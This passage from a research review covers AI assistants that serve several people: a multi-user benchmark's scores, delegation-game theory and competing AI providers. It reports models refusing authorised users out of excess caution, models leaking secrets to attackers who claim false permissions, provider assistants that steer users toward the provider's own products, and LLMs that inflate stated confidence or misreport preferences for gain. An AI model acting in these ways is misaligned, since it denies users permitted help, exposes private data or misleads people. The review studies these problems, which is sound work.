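| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

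Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Some of the high privacy scores reflect excessive caution, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 kept secrets almost perfectly but failed about four in ten authorised users.

Yang and colleagues reran some cases with one person speaking to find out how much of the difficulty comes from having several users. When a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars, success at scheduling meetings rose by 15 to 32 points across all four models. The participants' availability hadn't changed, so the models had failed mostly because they lost track of who had said what, and less because the calendars conflicted.

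The same comparison gave mixed results for privacy. GPT-5.2 revealed nothing when authorised users were present, but its privacy score fell to 68.1% when it was alone with an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with several users, losing 20.2 points of privacy over the conversation, compared with 6.6 points when it was alone with the attacker.

Models may also judge authority by job title. In one variant the most junior person had the highest authority level, and the instructions explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models scored about the same as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points.

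*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) enforces users' permissions in software instead of relying on the model to follow a prompt. The software reads the permissions before the model runs, gives the model one user's context at a time, and blocks any answer that contains a secret the recipient may not see. On four models, it met the privacy goal under every attack in the benchmark and raised the utility score by 0.28 to 0.39. But the software needs a written list of permissions, and nobody has a comparable list of what Ada and Ben want.

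### An agent for each principal

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives every principal a separate agent, and only the agents act. A delegation game consists of a set of strategies for each agent and two sets of payoffs, u for the agents and û for the principals. The principals' welfare is the average of their payoffs.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

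| | Motorway | Beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. It would be 4 if they split up. Even if each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants, the passengers lose 1 on average because the cars fail to cooperate. If a passenger would rather see the beach, control has also failed, because the car is pursuing the wrong aim.

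Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns what the players want, and capabilities, which concern how well they get it.

| Measure | What it compares | Value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | an agent's preferences with its principal's | identical preferences |
| Individual capability | an agent's payoff with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | a best response |
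| Collective alignment | the agents' preferences with one another's | identical preferences |
| Collective capability | the agents' welfare with their worst equilibrium and their best joint result | the best welfare their individual capabilities allow |

The four measures are provably independent, meaning any one can take any value while the other three stay fixed. The cars on the motorway are each as capable as possible, but their collective capability is 0. It would be 1 if they agreed to split up and tossed a coin to decide which would take the motorway.

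Perfect control, in which every agent has its principal's preferences and plays a best response, guarantees the principals very little. Sourbut and colleagues construct games with perfect control and a single equilibrium in which the principals lose almost the whole range between the best and worst conceivable welfare. The loss can be this large even when the agents' preferences are nearly identical.

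If the payoffs of all the principals are r times as large as those of their agents, in the units the measures use, the principals' loss of welfare is at most

(4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ · (1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) · (w* − w₀)].

The first term covers misaligned agents. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences. In the second term, w₀ is the agents' welfare in their worst equilibrium, w_ε is that welfare when they make errors of the size their individual capabilities allow, w* is their best attainable welfare, and CC is their collective capability. If the cars have the same preferences as their passengers, the bound is 0 + (3 − 3) + 1 × (4 − 3) = 1, which is exactly the welfare they lose. Collective alignment appears in a separate bound on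 how far the best attainable welfare falls short of giving everyone their favourite outcome.

When the ratio r differs between principals, the bound needs a further term. Even perfectly aligned, fully capable and cooperative agents then guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, which need not have the highest welfare. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents jointly fill the cupboard, and Ada's agent values every outcome at ten times what she does. The agents' values add up to 500 + 50 = 550 for 50 of each and 468 + 72 = 540 for 90 staples, so they make 50 of each. Ada's and Ben's own values then add up to 100, instead of the 118.8 they would get from 90 staples.

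Ada gains 3.2 from this, so she would want such an agent. She can't choose one in the model, because its principals take no actions, and Sourbut and colleagues leave games where principals act for future work. Giving each person a separate agent therefore doesn't settle how much each person's payoffs count, and the question comes up again when the agents have to agree with each other.

### Providers that compete for users

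In the models discussed so far, people may mislead an assistant. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study the reverse danger, that AI providers steer users toward actions the providers prefer. They extend the one-user model of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) to many users.

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model replies to anything a user writes.
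2. Each user sees the rules on offer and picks a provider.
3. Chance determines the state of the world, and each provider and user learns something about it.
4. Each user talks to the chosen model and then acts.

In the personalised game, a provider may use a different rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules meant for them. In the anonymous game, each provider uses one public rule for all users. A user's payoff depends only on their own action and the state, while a provider's may depend on the actions of all the users.

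Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs that are equally likely to be right for a patient. The right drug is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Each drug's maker knows which is right and offers her an assistant. Each maker values the right choice at 1 but a sale of its own drug at 2, so it prefers a sale even when its drug is wrong for the patient.

If neither assistant is informative, the doctor might always prescribe the first drug, which is right half the time. The second maker then gets 0.5. If it offers an honest assistant instead, the doctor will switch to that assistant, and the maker will get 1 for the right choice plus 2 × 0.5 for its sales, a total of 2. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both assistants to be uninformative. The makers' biases are opposite, so the average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus a constant.

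Weak Market Alignment generalises this cancelling of biases. It requires that, for some group of providers,

- provider j's payoff = Σᵢ λⱼᵢ · Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ, with an error of at most ε_P
- user i's payoff = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cᵢ, with an error of at most ε_U.

Here Fⱼᵢ is what provider j cares about in user i's action aᵢ when the state is y, and cⱼ and cᵢ are constants. The weights λⱼᵢ and wⱼᵢ must be nonnegative, λⱼᵢ must be positive wherever wⱼᵢ is, and every user must have at least one provider for which both are positive. No single provider has to be aligned with any user. But if both makers sold the first drug, their biases would not cancel and the condition would fail.

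Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium of the personalised game, user i's expected payoff is at least

Bᵢ − 2ε_U − 2ε_P · Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / λⱼᵢ), with the sum over providers whose wⱼᵢ is positive.

The benchmark Bᵢ is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what every provider in the group knows. When there are no errors, the proof is short:

1. Suppose a user gets less than Bᵢ. Any provider in the group could offer her the rule that gives her Bᵢ, and she would accept.
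2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by making this offer. Other users don't see it, so only the provider's payoff from this user can change. Her new action therefore can't raise Fⱼᵢ for any provider that puts weight on her.
3. Her payoff is a weighted sum of these terms, with no negative weights, so the offer can't raise it either. This contradicts the first step.

The second step fails in the anonymous game, because a provider can't inform one user without informing the others. Collina and colleagues show this with a guessing game, illustrated here with added numbers. Two users each try to guess a number from 1 to 20 that both providers know. A right guess is worth 1, abstaining 0.1 and a wrong guess 0. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so uninformed users abstain. The first provider gets 1/4 if the first user guesses right and 3/4 if the second user abstains. The second provider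 has the same payoffs with the users reversed.

A provider's payoff falls from 3/4 to 1/4 if it reveals the number publicly, so it is an equilibrium for both providers to reveal nothing. Each user then gets 0.1 instead of a possible 1, even though the market meets the weak condition exactly. With personalisation, the first provider gains 1/4 by telling only the first user, and the second gains 1/4 by telling only the second user. Both users then get 1, but the providers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and end up with 1/4 each.

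Anonymous providers can give a similar guarantee under Strong Market Alignment, which requires each provider's payoff to be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, again without negative weights. The simplest case also requires that a provider can reveal everything it knows. A provider that can't could use the first message to ask who the user is, then follow the rule that user prefers. Users would have no reason to lie, but the question would use up a round of conversation. The personalised guarantee still holds if a new user arrives whose interests fit neither condition, but the anonymous guarantee may not.

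Collina and colleagues tested the conditions on OpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from demographic groups and language models. They treated the groups as users and the models as providers. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model, and the match improved with more models. Errors were about 30–40% larger for the strong condition. The models weren't competing for users. The researchers also measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the largest errors. The test gives evidence about how varied models' opinions are, but it doesn't show that a real market would make providers honest.

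The theorem also doesn't resolve the conflict over the cupboard. In the theorem's setting, each user's payoff depends only on their own action, so two doctors can both get what they want. But Ada and Ben share the same paperclips and staples, whichever provider fills the cupboard.

### The five questions for the three models

| | Multi-user agent | Delegation game | Competing providers |
|---|---|---|---|
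| Who acts, and when? | users send messages and the agent responds, over one or more turns | only the agents, all at once | providers first, then users |
| Who knows what? | the agent knows everyone's authority and permissions, but not everything in their private contexts | all payoffs are known | payoffs are known; each player has private information about the state |
| Who receives what payoff? | the agent's objective is a weighted sum within hard limits | agents receive u and principals û | users are paid for their own action, providers for all users' actions |
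| Is the assistant committed? | a prompt gives it a policy, which it may break | no | yes |
| Solution concept | none; the test scores compliance | approximate Nash equilibrium, adjusted for cooperation | Nash equilibrium among providers, with users who respond optimally |

### Scripted users and strategic ones

Some of the simulated users in Muses-Bench are attackers who claim permissions they don't have. Most attempts fail, but the privacy scores show that some succeed. Unlike Ada, who misleads the assistant about what she likes, the attackers lie about who they are. They also follow a scripted type of attack instead of choosing whichever message would benefit them most. The requests in the instruction-following test are fixed text, while DeepSeek-V3, a language model, plays the users in the other two scenarios.

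The scores therefore don't show how an agent would cope with strategic raters or demonstrators like those in the earlier sections. In a scheduling task, suppose Ada and Ben are both free on Monday and Tuesday, but she prefers Tuesday and he prefers Monday. If Ada claims to be busy on Monday, the agent will choose Tuesday. This would count as a success on the test, because the time fits everyone's stated availability.

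Changing the model that simulates the users can change the results even when nobody tries to manipulate the agent. When Yang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o mini, which followed its negotiation instructions less reliably, success at scheduling meetings fell by 3 to 28 points.

Language models can simulate users who are more strategic than these. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept a model's answer and evidence fixed and asked the model to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, its reported confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found signs of deliberate misreporting under the Boston mechanism, a way of allocating places that gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. Under a more complicated mechanism,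 the agents' false reports often hurt them.

Neither experiment involved a shared assistant. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) comes closer to the three-person election, since it gives a model a voting rule and tests whether the model can find a false vote that benefits it. A computer can check every possible vote, so no human has to judge whether the model chose well. A similar test of a shared assistant would let simulated users choose their own messages and give each a payoff that depends on the assistant's final action.
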